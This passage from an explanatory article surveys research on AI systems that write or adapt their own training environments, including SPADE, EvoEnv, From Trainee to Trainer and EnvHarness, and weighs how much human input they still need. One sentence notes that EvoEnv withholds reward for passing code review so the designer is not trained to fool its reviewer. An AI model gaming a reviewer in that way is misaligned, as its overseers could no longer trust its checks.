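The versions without documents or memory peaked at around step 111 and then declined. Training on GPT-5.5's fixed pool peaked at around step 175. Full SPADE was still the strongest late in the run. By then, the agent succeeded 20% to 80% of the time in about a third of the game slots, a larger share than at the beginning. The designer had also learned to make some games harder. For example, the share of physics games that stated the necessary formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%.

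These results are good evidence that SPADE delayed a plateau, but the reasons are less certain. The comparison with GPT-5.5 changed the designer, removed the memory and fixed the pool all at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adapting to the learner. A run of 400 steps also can't show where the full system would stop improving. Liu and colleagues expect the designer to be one limit, because it can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express.

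### Environments that make their own problems

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, May 2026) tests a related system, EvoEnv, which needs no documents and starts from ten example programs. The same model writes environments and practises in them, but each environment generates problems with one-step answers, expresses them in words and scores the solver's answers.

The method uses tasks that, like factoring, are easier to set or check than to solve. For example, given the numbers 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13, a program might pick 8 and 13 and add them. The solver sees only the list and the total, 21, and must find any numbers from the list that add up to it. The problem must have a solution because the program started from one, and checking an answer only requires adding up the chosen numbers. With a longer list, finding a solution becomes much harder while checking stays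 easy. In other cases, such as finding the shortest route through a network, a model can write a program that computes the answer even if it can't reliably work through the same steps in words.

EvoEnv runs each new program several times and rejects it if it crashes, gives inconsistent results or produces problems that never vary. The scorer must accept the program's own answer and reject damaged versions of it. The model then reviews the code three times, and any objection keeps the program out of the pool. The designer earns no reward for passing this review, so training is less likely to teach it to fool the reviewer. Finally, the solver tries eight of the program's problems and must get some right and some wrong. The program must also not be too similar to earlier ones. EvoEnv retires each program after a fixed amount of use, and the designer can then be shown it as an example.

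Within 100 steps, the system added 840 environments. The solver's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the problems got harder, while its accuracy on 50 unseen hand-built environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. The table gives average scores on eight other tests.

| Model | Before training | Fixed maths problems | Fixed hand-built environments | EvoEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
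| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.4 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 71.0 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

The second and third models had already received extensive training in reasoning, so their gains suggest that adaptive environments can still help after the easy improvements have been made. Shi and colleagues think the fixed pools made these models worse because the tasks no longer suited the models. However, the same hand-built environments improved all three of SPADE's models, including one that reasoned at length before answering. Fixed pools therefore don't always harm capable models, and differences in training settings or tests may explain part of Shi and colleagues' result.

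EvoEnv's variety was also uneven, with 68% of its environments including some number theory. SPADE's version without documents peaked at about step 111, slightly later than the point where EvoEnv's run ended. Steps in the two systems aren't equivalent, but 100 steps may be too few to show whether a designer will stop producing new kinds of environments.

### Adapting environments that people built

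A model can also adapt an existing environment instead of writing a new one. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model adjusted a generator of grid puzzles in which several characters must reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. After each round of training, the model received a summary of its failures, then set how often each of eight grid sizes would appear, how many holes the grids would have, and how often a character would have to wait for another.

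The trained model chose better settings than the untrained model. With the trained model's settings, the solver produced valid routes for 51.7% of test puzzles with three characters, compared with 45.2% with the untrained model's. The trained model assigned few puzzles to the largest grids, where it was learning little, and concentrated on slightly smaller ones. This suggests that learning a task can make a model better at judging what to practise next. However, the loop lasted only three rounds, and Chen and colleagues chose the wording of the design instructions partly by comparing results on the test puzzles. The model could also adjust only 24 numbers, so it could not introduce a new kind of task.

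*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead alters existing environments from the outside and keeps their human-written scoring rules. In a simulated house, for example, the task may be to put a clean mug on a desk. If the agent always succeeds, the system can hide the mug in a drawer, shorten the room descriptions or add a second chore. If the agent always fails, the system can clean the mug in advance. A language model chooses the changes based on the agent's attempts, then has the agent try the altered task to check whether it is solvable and still challenging.

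In most of these experiments, the agent's weights stayed fixed, and the system extracted written advice from the agent's attempts. Huang and colleagues measured how well the agent repaired real software with this advice as the number of practice environments grew. With 300 adapted environments, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 54.8% and was still increasing. It had leveled off at 52.1% with the original environments and 50.4% with generated ones. When they trained a model's weights instead, adapted environments improved three of four scores, and the fourth fell slightly.

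A trusted scoring rule removes one source of error, but it also restricts the tasks. The system can make the mug harder to find, for example, but it can't change the goal of putting the mug on the desk. Combining chores adds variety, although somebody has to write each chore first.

### What people still supply

People no longer have to write each environment, but they still provide much of the material. SPADE draws on 15,000 documents for its games and another 15,000 for its tools. The pipeline in *Micius-Flash* (2026) starts from real situations in the semiconductor industry that experts have reviewed. *Agent-World* (2026) fills its databases with information from the web, and the method in *Envs-FORGE* (2026) makes tested tasks harder, easier or more varied to suit the learner. DeepSeek learns from people who use its model for their own work which situations the model handles badly.

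People also choose which skills the games cover. When Liu and colleagues cut SPADE's list of skills from six to two, its best average fell from 58.3 to 53.7, losing more than half of its gain. The designer could in principle have written any game, but it didn't make up for the missing skills by itself.

Generated code now does much of the scoring, and other models can review that code. Human judgement still shapes the instructions that define a good environment and the benchmarks that developers use to decide whether training worked. These systems are also largely limited to tasks whose results a program can check. In the booking system, a program can confirm the date and price of a room, but it can't easily measure whether the agent treated a frustrated guest kindly.

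### Is the supply still limited?

The more optimistic researchers argue that programs remove the restriction that held back earlier generators. Liu and colleagues point out that Python can express any environment a computer can run, which gives a designer the kind of vast task space Clune called for in 2019. Shi and colleagues suggest that stable self-improvement may depend on models learning to construct the environments that train them. DeepSeek reports that its model can already build some of its own tasks, though far from perfectly. It also reports that improving the supply of tasks currently brings much larger gains than inventing new training algorithms.

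Others doubt that a model can supply its own training tasks indefinitely. *SPICE*, whose system draws its problems from documents, argues that a closed loop can only recombine what it already contains, so a self-improving system has to interact with something outside itself. Huang and colleagues raise the more practical objection that environments and scoring rules written by language models take substantial resources to filter and may still be wrong afterwards, so they prefer to reuse ones that people have tested.

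The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about how much outside input a generator needs. Bo Liu worked on both SPICE and SPADE, and SPADE's results support using outside documents as well as generated environments. Developers already have a huge supply of material if a large collection of documents is enough. But if progress depends on feedback from people doing real work, the supply will grow only as fast as people use the models and report where they fail.

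Laboratories have released little of the evidence that could settle this. According to *Agent World Model*, DeepSeek published neither the environments for V3.2 nor the pipeline that made them. DeepSeek's 2026 account of task synthesis describes the process but omits the number of tasks, the share that inspectors rejected, the amount of human work and the gain from each additional batch. Academic groups have been more open. The Agent World Model pipeline is public, and SPADE's generated environments and source documents are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Outsiders can therefore study the effects of training on generated environments for a few hundred steps, but not whether the gains continue at the scale of a leading laboratory.
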